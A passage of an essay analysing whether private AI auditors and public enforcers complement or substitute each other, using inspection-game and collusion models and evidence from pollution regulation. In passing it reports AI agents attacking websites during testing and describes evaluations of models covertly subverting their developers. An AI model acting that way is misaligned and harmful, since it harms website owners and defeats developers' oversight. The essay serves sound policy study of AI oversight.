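# Private auditors and public enforcers of AI developers: complements or substitutes?

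## What are complements and substitutes in the oversight of AI developers?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Private organisations test these models and examine how the developers handle safety, usually under contract with them. Government bodies do some of the same testing, and a few can also demand documents, order changes or seek penalties. Economists call two goods complements when more of one makes the other worth more, as with cars and petrol, and substitutes when more of one makes the other worth less, as with tea and coffee. Much of the argument about how to supervise AI developers depends on whether private and public oversight are complements or substitutes in this sense.

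The question became urgent in 2026, after AI agents attacked business and government websites during testing and the heads of leading developers promised to let third-party auditors evaluate their models, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* recounts. That year, governments also used their own powers on the same companies. The European Union began enforcing its AI Act in August, and California sued OpenAI in November.

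### Five functions

In a talk on competition law, Kovacic (2003), then general counsel of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), divided law enforcement into four functions: monitoring behaviour, prosecuting apparent violations, deciding guilt and imposing sanctions. A government can do all four itself or let private parties do part of any of them, even running prisons. Oversight of AI developers can be divided in much the same way if prosecution and sanctions count as one function. It also needs two functions that Kovacic's list lacks, because the standards are still unsettled and because hired outsiders, who should themselves be checked, do much of the monitoring. The five functions are therefore: setting standards, gathering evidence, judging it, imposing consequences, and checking the auditors.

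OpenAI is a convenient example because it announced a programme of outside assessors on 16 November 2026, the same day California took it to court.

OpenAI writes some of its standards itself and has agreed to others. In September 2026, its executives and those of five other firms signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The law sets other standards, and only these bind OpenAI whether or not it agrees to them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks such as loss of control and cyber offence.

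Private and public bodies can both gather evidence, but on very different terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they get model checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers. OpenAI decides the limits of that access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over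 time.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that polices general-purpose models, can investigate OpenAI without its permission. It can send a legally binding request for information and, if the answers fall short, conduct its own evaluation of the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. California's attorney general had a similar power and served OpenAI with a subpoena in October.

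Somebody then has to judge the evidence. Apollo will judge four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the claims from Apollo's announcement: that training did not reward subversion, that hard testing does not bring it out, that no model has attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Six people have four months for this and will publish two reports, but their conclusions will not be binding. In the Californian case, a judge decides on the attorney general's allegations, and no court has ruled yet. The AI Office can both investigate a provider and decide to fine it.

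Private bodies are weakest at imposing consequences. Apollo's main sanction is publicity, and OpenAI has some control over that. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Customers, insurers and investors may or may not act on a bad report. By contrast, the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announces a lawsuit, which Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants injunctions,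 the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves.

So far, hardly anybody checks the auditors. OpenAI's own protocols set rules on its assessors' conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, although OpenAI is the company being assessed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want the companies to give them access again. California's governor signed two laws in 2026 that begin to address the problem, one on standards for "independent verification organizations" and one creating a registry of evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accountants of companies listed in the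 United States. Government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation.

### Four kinds of body

A private auditor is a non-government organisation that checks a developer's safety claims or practices against a standard and reports a conclusion. A capability evaluator tests what a model can do or tends to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes nearly the same distinction between assessments that confirm whether a developer's own testing supports its conclusions and assessments that apply independent methods. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* likewise lists reviews of the company's methodology separately from sessions in which outside experts probe a model directly.

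The same organisation often both audits developers and tests their models. METR, a research nonprofit, acted as an auditor when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR both tested the participating companies' most capable internal models and studied how those companies used and monitored AI. The participants approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. Apollo acts as an auditor when it assesses its four claims about OpenAI. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, leads the work of Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. None of these auditors has any power beyond its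 contract and its freedom to publish.

Pattern Labs and the evaluation lab of the data company Scale AI are capability evaluators. They have no greater powers and can have less access. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer could.

Public evaluators are government bodies that test models but cannot punish anyone. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their testing before release has found safety problems that developers then fixed, so they can be useful without the power to penalize. They can also use outside testers. In early 2025 the US center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, testing would be voluntary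 and developers could choose whether to share the results with the government.

A public enforcer can compel information, order changes, restrict a product or impose penalties, in some places through a court. Examples include the AI Office, California's attorney general and the FTC, which has opened an industry-wide probe of AI developers. The extent of these powers is partly untested. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions, and notes that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

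Several of these bodies can test the same model. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), an answer about outside testing of OpenAI's o3 model lists the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. All five were involved because OpenAI worked with them, and none could have fined the company.

### What the two words mean

Two layers of oversight are complements if each is worth more when the other does more, and substitutes if each is worth less. The same two layers can be either, depending on how they divide the work.

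Suppose a developer's safeguards contain a serious flaw. A private auditor finds it with probability *p*, and a public enforcer independently finds it with probability *q*. If either discovery is enough to get the flaw fixed, the chance of a fix is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Raising *p* from 40% to 60% adds 16 percentage points to that chance if the enforcer finds 20% of such flaws, but only 4 points if the enforcer finds 80%, because it would have caught most of them anyway. The auditor and the enforcer are substitutes in this case, since improving one adds less when the other finds more flaws.

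An auditor and an enforcer are complements when a better enforcer makes improvements in the auditor more valuable. Suppose only the auditor has the skill to find a flaw, which it does with probability *p*, and only the enforcer can make the developer repair it, which it does with probability *q*. The chance of a fix is then *p* × *q*. Raising *p* by 20 percentage points increases that chance by 4 points when *q* is 20% and by 16 points when *q* is 80%.

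Two bodies tend to be substitutes when they perform the same one of the five functions for the same company, and complements when they perform successive functions, as when one finds violations and the other punishes them. Real bodies overlap in some functions and not in others, so anyone who says that auditors and enforcers are complements should specify which functions they mean.

Two layers of oversight can be substitutes without either being enough on its own. A second layer that raises the chance of catching a flaw by four percentage points may be well worth paying for if the flaw could let somebody build a weapon.

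### A design choice and a behavioural effect

People who argue about complements and substitutes are often answering different questions. One is a design question about whether a country should have private auditors, public enforcers, or both. The other is about behaviour once both exist, and asks whether one body works harder or eases off when the other works harder. One body's effort crowds out the other's if it causes the other to do less, and crowds it in if it causes the other to do more.

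In an early paper on the question, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) wrote that people should view private auditing as "a complement to, rather than a substitute, for governmental regulation". Part of their reason, given in a footnote, was that outsiders cannot verify every important claim and somebody still has to align developers' incentives with the public interest. Two of the five lead authors worked at OpenAI, as did several others on the long author list; most of the rest came from universities, think tanks and other companies. The paper described four forms of auditing: by an independent body with government-backed power to impose sanctions, by several agencies within government, by private expert organisations, or by the developer itself with some of the results made public. It also raised the idea of a "regulatory market", in which government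 sets the outcomes and private bodies compete to design and carry out the detailed oversight, but its view of private auditing as a complement applied whether or not a country tried this. Brundage, Avin and colleagues also wanted government and civil society to hold the auditors to account, though they doubted that licensing auditors was feasible.

"Complement" in that sentence means that both layers should exist. Six years later, Brundage and colleagues still held this position and added that private bodies should do most of the auditing, under government supervision. Several of the 2026 authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain from such an arrangement, though this doesn't refute their argument. A country could follow the advice fully without learning whether either the private bodies or the government will put in the effort that the plan assumes.

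Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to hire a licensed auditor each year and also lets an agency inspect the developer at will. The agency has forty inspectors and several other industries to watch, so when clean audit reports come in, its head reasonably sends the inspectors elsewhere. The auditors may skip a tedious test because they assume the agency would catch anything serious. The developer then faces less scrutiny than the legislators expected, even though everyone has obeyed the law. This crowding out can cancel all of the benefit of a second layer of oversight or only part of it, in which case the developer still faces more scrutiny than it would from either layer alone.

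Kovacic suspected that something related had happened in American competition law, which lets private parties sue for three times their losses alongside the government's own cases. By 1975 private plaintiffs had filed about 45 suits against IBM, with claims totaling more than $4 billion, while the Department of Justice pursued its own case to break up the company. Judges could not reduce the tripled damages, so in his account they made violations harder to prove, and some of the new rules also applied to government prosecutors. Private suits would thus have weakened public enforcement, even though the statute still provided for both. He called this a hypothesis that he could not rigorously prove. Plaintiffs seeking damages also differ greatly from auditors paid by the company they audit, so the case shows one way such effects could arise but provides little evidence of their size in AI.

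Public enforcement can also crowd in private auditing, meaning that it leads to more or better audits. In its first requests for information, sent in late August 2026 (on the 29th according to Mondaq, on the 24th according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), the AI Office asked about independent external evaluations of models, among other subjects. A developer that expects this question has a reason to commission more such evaluations, and an evaluator who expects an enforcer to read the result has a reason to take more care.

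There is already disagreement in California about which effect will be stronger. Bauer-Kahan thinks that strong legal requirements can stop companies from staging tests for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expects organisations to do the minimum if they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors would then have less support inside the company for deeper changes. Both views are predictions, since the rules are too new for there to be evidence of how companies respond to them.

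## When does one monitor's effort reduce the other's?

For about fifty years, economists have studied problems like the one that divides Bauer-Kahan and O'Shaughnessy, mostly in the context of polluters, tax inspectors and company managers. Their models can't settle the Californian argument, but writing one down requires stating what each monitor wants and knows, and the answer depends heavily on both. The three models below are as simple as possible. They use illustrative numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured the corresponding quantities for AI developers.

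### Two monitors looking for the same flaw

At least one of the two monitors finds the serious flaw from earlier with probability *p* + *q* − *pq*, but now the auditor chooses *p* and the enforcer chooses *q*. Each values detection at *V*, whoever achieves it. The auditor's cost is *kp*²/2 and the enforcer's is *kq*²/2, so adding a percentage point to a high detection probability costs much more than adding one to a low probability. We set *V*/*k* to 0.6 and assume for now that each monitor knows the other's probability of finding the flaw.

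An enforcer working alone increases its effort until the marginal cost equals the marginal benefit, at *q* = *V*/*k* = 0.60. When there is also an auditor, the enforcer's effort helps only if the auditor misses the flaw, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. The enforcer's best choice is then *q* = 0.6(1 − *p*). By the same reasoning, the auditor's best choice is *p* = 0.6(1 − *q*). Both equations hold only when *p* = *q* = 0.375.

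The enforcer now makes over a third less effort than it did alone, which is substantial crowding out. Yet the two together find the flaw with probability 0.609, slightly more often than the lone enforcer, and they spend less, 0.141*k* in total compared with 0.18*k*, because two moderate efforts cost less than one large one. If *V* is also what detection is worth to the public, a planner who could dictate both efforts would choose the same 0.375 for each. So a fall in an agency's inspections after auditors arrive is not in itself a loss. A critic would have to show that detection fell too far, or that the public values detection more than either monitor does. The latter is quite plausible for AI, and a public that cares mainly about detection would be disappointed that a second monitor raised it by less than one percentage point.

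A weak auditor can slightly reduce combined detection. If the auditor finds only 10% of flaws and the enforcer knows it, the enforcer chooses a detection rate of 0.54 and combined detection is 0.586. With these numbers, any auditor that finds less than a third of flaws brings combined detection below 0.60, though the enforcer's savings outweigh this loss if *V* is the right value.

Things go much more wrong when the enforcer is mistaken about the auditor. Suppose that it believes the auditor detects 60% of flaws when the truth is 10%. It then chooses 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and combined detection drops to 0.316, about half of what the enforcer managed alone. The enforcer needn't be foolish to make this mistake, because a clean report from a careless auditor looks much like a clean report from a careful one. A back-check, in which a second body repeats part of an audit to test its accuracy, would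 help to correct the belief. (The model also assumes that the two monitors' errors are unrelated. If both rely on the same tests, they will find less together than these figures imply.)

### A chain of two steps

Now suppose the monitors work in sequence, with the auditor finding a violation with probability *x* and the enforcer acting on a finding with probability *y*. The probability of a penalty is then *xy*. Suppose also that each monitor values a penalty at 10 and that full effort costs 4, with partial effort costing proportionally less. The auditor's payoff is 10*xy* − 4*x*, so more auditing is worthwhile only if the enforcer acts on more than 40% of findings. Likewise, more enforcement is worthwhile only if the auditor finds more than 40% of violations.

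In this case, more effort by one monitor leads the other to do more. If auditors find 30% of violations, an enforcer that acted on every finding would gain 3 and spend 4, so it does nothing. If auditors find 50%, the enforcer would gain 5 and still spend 4, so it acts on every finding, and the probability that a violation is penalized rises from zero to 50%. This gives auditors a reason to work even harder.

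If both monitors do nothing, that is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The auditor doesn't look for violations because nobody would act on them, and the agency never builds the capacity to act because no findings arrive. Complements are more fragile than substitutes in this respect, because when one monitor in a chain gives up, the other does too, whereas a substitute would work harder.

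With the costs and values of the previous model (*V*/*k* = 0.6 and costs that rise with the square of effort), the only equilibrium is for both monitors to do nothing. Each monitor's best reply is 60% of the other's effort, so if one starts at 1, the replies shrink towards zero through 0.6, 0.36 and 0.22. The two would end up penalising nobody, whereas they would have found 61% of flaws by checking the same thing.

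A legislature that wants a chain therefore has to get at least one of the two bodies past the threshold by other means, such as requiring audits of a certain depth or obliging the agency to respond to every adverse finding. The model also assumes that the auditor wants the developer to be penalized, which is doubtful if the developer pays the auditor.

### An inspection game

In both models so far, the flaw or violation already existed. But a developer can decide whether to break a rule, and will consider how likely it is to be caught. Economists study this choice with inspection games. Suppose the developer gains 4 by violating a rule, perhaps by skipping a legally required safety test, and pays a fine of 10 if either monitor catches it. An inspection costs the enforcer 1 and always reveals a violation. The enforcer gains 10 for each violation it catches that the auditor missed. The developer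 and the enforcer each choose without knowing what the other will do.

Without an auditor, the developer would always comply if the enforcer always inspected, making the inspections a waste, and would always violate if the enforcer never inspected. In the only equilibrium, both act at random, at rates that leave the other with nothing to gain by switching. The developer is indifferent when the expected fine equals its gain of 4 from violating, which happens when the enforcer inspects 40% of the time. The enforcer is indifferent when the expected benefit of inspecting, 10 times the violation rate, equals the inspection cost of 1, which happens when the developer violates 10% of the time.

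Each side's rate thus depends on the *other* side's payoffs. Doubling the fine to 20 halves inspections to 20% and leaves violations at 10%. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derived the same structure for training one AI model to answer questions and another to decide when to check the answers. In their formula, the penalty affects how often the checker checks but not how often the first model misbehaves, and the numbers above, with the original fine of 10, give the same 40% and 10%. They also pointed out that players who learn gradually will not generally settle at this equilibrium, so such percentages should not be read as forecasts.

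Suppose an honest, independent auditor now catches 20% of violations, whatever the enforcer does. If the enforcer inspects at rate *s*, the chance that somebody catches a violation is 0.2 + 0.8*s*. The developer is still indifferent when this chance is 40%, so inspections fall to 25%. An inspection is useful only when the auditor has missed the violation, so the enforcer's expected gain is 8 times the violation rate. Inspecting is therefore worth the cost only once the violation rate reaches 12.5%, a quarter higher than without the auditor.

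| Share of violations the auditor catches | How often the enforcer inspects | How often the developer violates | How often a violation escapes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 25% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 8.6% |
| 39% | 1.6% | 16.4% | 9.8% |
| Above 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Above 40%, the auditor alone deters the developer, because the expected fine exceeds 4 even without inspections. Improving a mediocre auditor therefore raises the violation rate up to that point and then suddenly lowers it. The drop would be more gradual with many developers who gain different amounts from violating, since each would have its own threshold. Letting the enforcer read the audit report first makes little difference. If the enforcer inspects only after a clean report, the violation rate with the 20% auditor is 12.2% instead of 12.5%.

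Assuming that inspections catch every violation is generous for AI, where tests miss a lot. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) generalizes the game so that an inspection catches a violator only with some probability. If that probability is 50% and there is no auditor, the enforcer in the example has to inspect 80% of the time, and violations rise to 20%. If the probability is below 40%, even constant inspection won't deter the developer.

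### Why a published inspection rate helps

The perverse result arises because the enforcer inspects only if enough developers cheat to make inspecting worthwhile. The auditor catches some of the cheaters, leaving fewer to find, so more developers have to cheat before the enforcer inspects.

An enforcer that commits to an inspection rate in advance doesn't have this problem. Without an auditor, the developer complies if the enforcer announces that it will inspect slightly more than 40% of the time. With the 20% auditor, slightly more than 25% is enough. There are no violations in either case, but the auditor lets the enforcer make about 15 fewer inspections in every 100 occasions.

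Suppose that the enforcer's gain of 10 is the harm it averts by catching a violation in time. Without commitment, inspections and undetected violations together cost an average of 1.0 per occasion, both without an auditor (0.4 for inspections and 0.6 for harm) and with one (0.25 and 0.75). The auditor therefore saves nothing, and its fee is an extra cost. With commitment, the auditor reduces the average cost from about 0.40 to 0.25, so it is worth 0.15 per occasion.

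Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, called an inspector a "leader" if it announces a strategy and commits to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves that being a leader benefits the inspector in a game where it has only a few inspections to spread over many periods and the other side can count them. If a law provides for two inspections a year and both have happened by June, the developer can break the rules until January without being inspected. The enforcer should therefore publish the rate of inspections and keep the dates secret.

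An agency's commitment to inspect is hard to maintain because, when it works, every developer complies and inspectors find nothing. The agency head with forty inspectors will then again be tempted to send them elsewhere. A statute that set and funded a minimum inspection rate would take that decision away from the agency.

### Paying enforcers by results

The enforcer in the inspection game gains from catching violators. In the 1970s, scholars debated whether this kind of reward could allow private enforcers to replace public ones. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed that private people and firms investigate and prosecute offences. A successful enforcer would keep the fine, and an unsuccessful one would pay the defendant's legal costs. Their concern was bribery. An official usually gains less from a conviction than the offender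 loses by it, so both can benefit from a bribe. An enforcer who would keep the whole fine has no reason to accept less.

Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, argued that private enforcers would catch too many offenders. Catching offenders is expensive, so a sensible government sets a high fine and catches few of them. The same high fine would lead private enforcers to spend more on catching people, which would undo the savings. Landes and Posner added that they were comparing private enforcers with an ideal public agency, and that a case for real agencies would need further argument.

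Polinsky's *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (1979) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for very harmful activities. Private enforcers have to cover their costs from fines. When a violation does enormous damage, the best policy is to deter almost everyone. That requires expensive monitoring but yields little in fines because hardly anyone offends, so no private firm would pay for it. In his model, public enforcement is then better even if it costs much more. In one of his examples, a single private enforcer does best when the damage is low, competing private enforcers when it is moderate, and a public agency when it is high. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* contains a stronger version of this point, in which a monitor paid per detection foresees that strong deterrence will reduce its income.

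If the harms from frontier AI could be as large as legislators fear, Polinsky's argument is the more relevant one. It doesn't transfer directly, because auditors like Apollo and METR don't depend on fines for income. But it is a reason to be cautious about any scheme that rewards a monitor for the number of violations it finds, including one in which a public agency has to justify its budget by that number.

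These papers mostly compare one kind of enforcer with another and devote less space to two that work side by side. Landes and Posner did remark that an offender has little reason to bribe an enforcer if another is free to bring the same case, since the bribe doesn't buy immunity. They made an exception for cases where the first enforcer has a "corner" on the incriminating information. This exception could be more important than the rule for AI developers, because an auditor with access to source code and training records may be the only outsider who has seen them. An enforcer that doesn't know what to ask for poses little threat to a developer with a friendly auditor.

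### Auditors who might collude with the firm

Economists use "collusion" broadly here. A bribe could be cash, a future job or, for an AI evaluator, another invitation to test the company's models. The caution that Bauer-Kahan described among evaluators is a mild form of the same problem.

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models shareholders who use auditors to check on a manager. Internal auditors are free but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are expensive but never collude. The best contract may be to use the external auditors at random. This is an attractive model for a public enforcer, which could inspect occasionally and so deter private auditors from colluding with developers the rest of the time.

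The same paper also finds that a heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe he may offer, which makes it more expensive to keep the auditor honest. If this applies to AI, a government that increases its fines could make private audits less reliable unless it also protects the auditors. Public enforcement would then crowd out private auditing without reducing the auditor's workload.

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, showed how two auditors who would both take bribes can police each other. Suppose a firm hides a gain of 10, so it can offer each auditor at most 5. If the auditors' reports disagree, the one who told the truth earns 6 and the one who lied loses 6. An auditor who expects the other to lie gets 6 by being honest and 5 by lying. An auditor who expects the other to be honest gets 0 by being honest and 5 − 6 = −1 by lying.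 Each auditor therefore does better by being honest in both cases, and since their reports then agree, the rewards never have to be paid.

Auditing everything twice is expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée asked whether it would be enough to send the second auditor only some of the time. It is enough if the second auditor sometimes knows it is second and the firm can't tell when it knows. It isn't enough if auditors always know whether they are first or second, or if they never know. A second auditor that knows it is second can earn a reward by exposing the first, so it demands a bribe too large to be worthwhile for a firm that has already bribed the first.

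I don't expect this to work as neatly for AI. The 1996 model requires that the two auditors can't talk to each other. The paper justifies this by assuming a very large pool of auditors, and it notes that repetition makes collusion more likely.

 AI evaluation is a small field in which the same few organisations meet the same few developers again and again.

Another way to protect monitors from capture is to give each of them only part of the job. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that splitting tasks and information among several self-interested regulators can leave each less free to do the firm favours. A regulator with only part of the information has less to offer the firm, and the firm finds it harder to strike a deal when it can't fully guess what the regulator knows. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple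 regulators*, traced the existence of multiple regulators to governments' difficulty in committing to future policy.

Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, came closest to claiming that two layers of monitoring are complements. In their model, a firm decides whether to take costly care to make an accident less likely. One monitor may inspect before any accident, and the firm loses its reward for a clean record if the inspector reports carelessness. Another may investigate after an accident, when the firm has nothing left for the state to seize.

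If both monitors are honest, the best policy is never to conduct the later investigation, because it can't punish a firm with no assets and so adds cost without adding deterrence. If the monitors are corruptible, a separate investigator might discover both the firm's carelessness and its bribe to the inspector. This makes the inspector harder to bribe, so it becomes cheaper to keep him honest and worthwhile to send him more often. Because either monitor might be corrupt, each makes the other more valuable.

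Hiriart and colleagues used the result to support Canada's decision to take accident investigations away from the transport department that also regulated aviation, and to question a merger of safety offices at the US Department of Energy. Their argument is limited because they ruled out collusion between the two monitors, and because a large AI developer has plenty of assets to lose after an accident, so later penalties could deter it even if every monitor were honest. They also cited work by Shleifer and Vishny in which several officials each demand a bribe from a firm and the total becomes excessive.

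### When customers watch less

Burnat and Davidson's *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. In its model, an AI vendor decides how much to spend on reducing harm (mitigation), and a deployer, a business that uses the vendor's system, monitors the system after adopting it. The deployer monitors less if switching vendors is expensive, because evidence of a problem is of little use to a customer who can't leave. Independent audits increase the vendor's chance of facing a penalty.

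The vendor's choice of mitigation is

*e* = (*λF*/*k*)(*H* + *Δ*),

where *λF* is the scale of penalties, *k* reflects the cost of mitigation, *H* is the pressure from the vendor's own disclosures and the deployer's monitoring, and *Δ* is the pressure from independent audits. More auditing leads to more mitigation. The deployer then has less harm to worry about and monitors less, which lowers *H* and takes back some of the gain. Burnat and Davidson proved that this "attenuates but never reverses" the benefit.

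Their example shows only a large increase in audits. With expensive switching and no audits, mitigation is 0.23, when 0.60 would eliminate harm. Cheaper switching raises it to 0.33. Adding audits with *Δ* = 1 raises it to 0.60, and the deployer stops monitoring because there is nothing left to find. The attenuation is visible with a smaller increase in audits. Solving the same equations with cheap switching and *Δ* = 0.1 shows that monitoring falls from 0.101 to 0.077 and mitigation rises from 0.328 to 0.396, so about 70% of the audits' direct effect remains.

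The gain can't be reversed because, if audits lowered mitigation, more harm would remain, the deployer would monitor *more*, and the vendor would face greater pressure to mitigate from both sides. The deployer monitors less only because the system has become safer. The enforcer in the inspection game instead reduces its effort because the auditor catches some of the violations it would otherwise have caught, even though violations have become more common.

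This result is reassuring about customers, but we can infer little about governments from it, because the deployer is the monitor that eases off in the model and the state's penalties are fixed. Suppose the regulator responds to the new audits by cutting expected penalties by a quarter. With *Δ* = 0.1, mitigation is then 0.322, slightly lower than with no audits. Burnat and Davidson warned that ceremonial or captured audits add little to *Δ*, and they described their numbers as illustrative.

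### What makes the layers complements or substitutes

The effect of auditing on the enforcer's effort depends heavily on what the auditor tells the enforcer. Suppose that 5% of firms are violating a rule, and that an inspection again costs 1 and gains 10 if it finds a violation. Inspecting a random firm gains 0.5 on average, which is less than the cost, so the enforcer does not inspect. Now suppose that auditors raise concerns about 20% of firms, and that this group includes 80% of the violators. A fifth of the firms in the group are violating, so inspecting one of them gains 2 on average, which is more than the cost. The enforcer will inspect these firms if the auditors share their concerns, but will still inspect none if the concerns stay confidential. Auditors and enforcers who work in sequence are therefore complements only if the auditors' findings reach the enforcer.

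Substitution does little damage if the enforcer knows how good the auditor is and cares about detection as much as the public does. It becomes dangerous when the enforcer overrates the auditor. This is likely in a new field with few track records, such as AI auditing, so the enforcer would be wise to keep up its own effort until it has tested some audits itself.

How freely the enforcer can cut back on inspections also matters. When it decides case by case whether an inspection is worthwhile, a partly effective auditor can leave the public no better off. When it has committed to enough inspections to deter violations, the auditor lets it achieve the same deterrence with fewer inspections. The two are still substitutes, but the public keeps the savings.

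The possibility of capture, by contrast, makes the auditor and enforcer more likely to be complements, because an enforcer that might expose a dishonest auditor makes the auditor's reports more believable. The enforcer needs its own access to the evidence to do this, since it can't rely on a report written by a captured auditor.

Auditors and enforcers complement each other only if both put in a minimum of effort. If an agency has nobody to read audit reports, auditors have little reason to write good ones, and more audits won't help until somebody at the agency can act on them.

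## What happened where private and public monitors watched the same firms?

Nobody has yet measured how auditors and enforcers affect each other in AI, so the evidence comes from other fields. The most direct test concerns pollution in the United States, where every major environmental statute lets private citizens sue. In *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, Langpap and Shimshack (2010) found that these suits increased public monitoring but significantly reduced public sanctions.

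### Citizen suits and hockey fights

Comparing places with many suits to places with few would be misleading, because citizens may sue when the local agency is lax or when a plant is so dirty that the agency is already pursuing it. Langpap and Shimshack therefore used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that changes the number of private suits but affects the agency only through those suits. They took their instruments from the judiciary, since citizens have more reason to sue where the courts give them a better chance. But the government's own cases can end up before the same judges, so the courts could also affect public sanctions directly. That would make the estimate for sanctions less reliable than the one for monitoring.

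The two findings are compatible because a lawsuit performs two of the five functions, supplying both evidence and a consequence. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, citizens must generally notify the agency and the polluter 60 days before suing, which gives the agency a reason to inspect the suspect plant. If a court is likely to make the plant clean up and pay, an agency with few lawyers can sensibly use them elsewhere. This is only the most natural explanation, but it fits the models above.

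Polluters faced more punishment overall only if citizens added more than the agency withdrew. If citizens win ten penalties and the agency responds by imposing four fewer, polluters face six more than before, but if it imposes twelve fewer, they face two fewer. Lost public sanctions matter because traditional monitoring and enforcement deter violations to an important degree, though not without limit, according to *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* (Alm and Shimshack, 2014), a review of research on pollution, workplace safety and tax.

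An AI auditor can't fine anyone, so an agency is less able to leave punishment to it. The agency could still decide that an audit finding and a promise to fix the problem are punishment enough. The encouraging result about monitoring applies to AI auditing only if the auditor must tell the agency what it found, as citizens must before they sue.

DeAngelo, Humphreys and Reimers (2017), in *Are public and private enforcement complements or substitutes?*, used event-by-event records from the National Hockey League, treating referees as public enforcers and fights between players as private enforcement. Fighting improved behaviour only when refereeing was lacking, while refereeing worked with or without fighting.

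If referees make fighting less useful for preventing fouls, fighting must also make referees less useful. Suppose a match would have ten fouls with no enforcement, eight with fighting alone, and five with referees, whether or not anybody fights. A referee then prevents five fouls if players don't police each other by fighting, and still prevents three if they do.

This hockey study deserves little weight in the argument about AI. A player who starts a fight is punishing a foul that everyone on the ice could see, whereas an AI auditor cannot punish and is useful mainly for finding what nobody else has seen. The nearest equivalent of a hockey fight would be a customer boycott. At most, the result is a reason to doubt that such public pressure adds much where an enforcer is already active.

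A laboratory experiment suggests a different danger, that temporary public enforcement can weaken private checks. In *The perils of government enforcement*, Romaniuc, Farrow and colleagues (2016) had groups of four play a game in which each player could contribute to a common good or free-ride on the others. Players could send each other points of disapproval, and in some sessions the experimenters added a central fine. Contributions were higher with both than with disapproval alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the experimenters removed the fine, cooperation fell below the level in groups that had never had one. Players who had never faced the fine typically gave more after receiving about 15 of a possible 30 points of disapproval, while those who had faced it didn't respond even to slightly more than 20. This game is not a sound basis for predicting how AI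 companies would behave, but a legislature planning temporary enforcement shouldn't assume that private checks will recover fully afterwards.

### Better audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on private auditors who report to a public regulator comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and sends a report to the plant and the board. An audit firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board can decertify a firm that files false reports.

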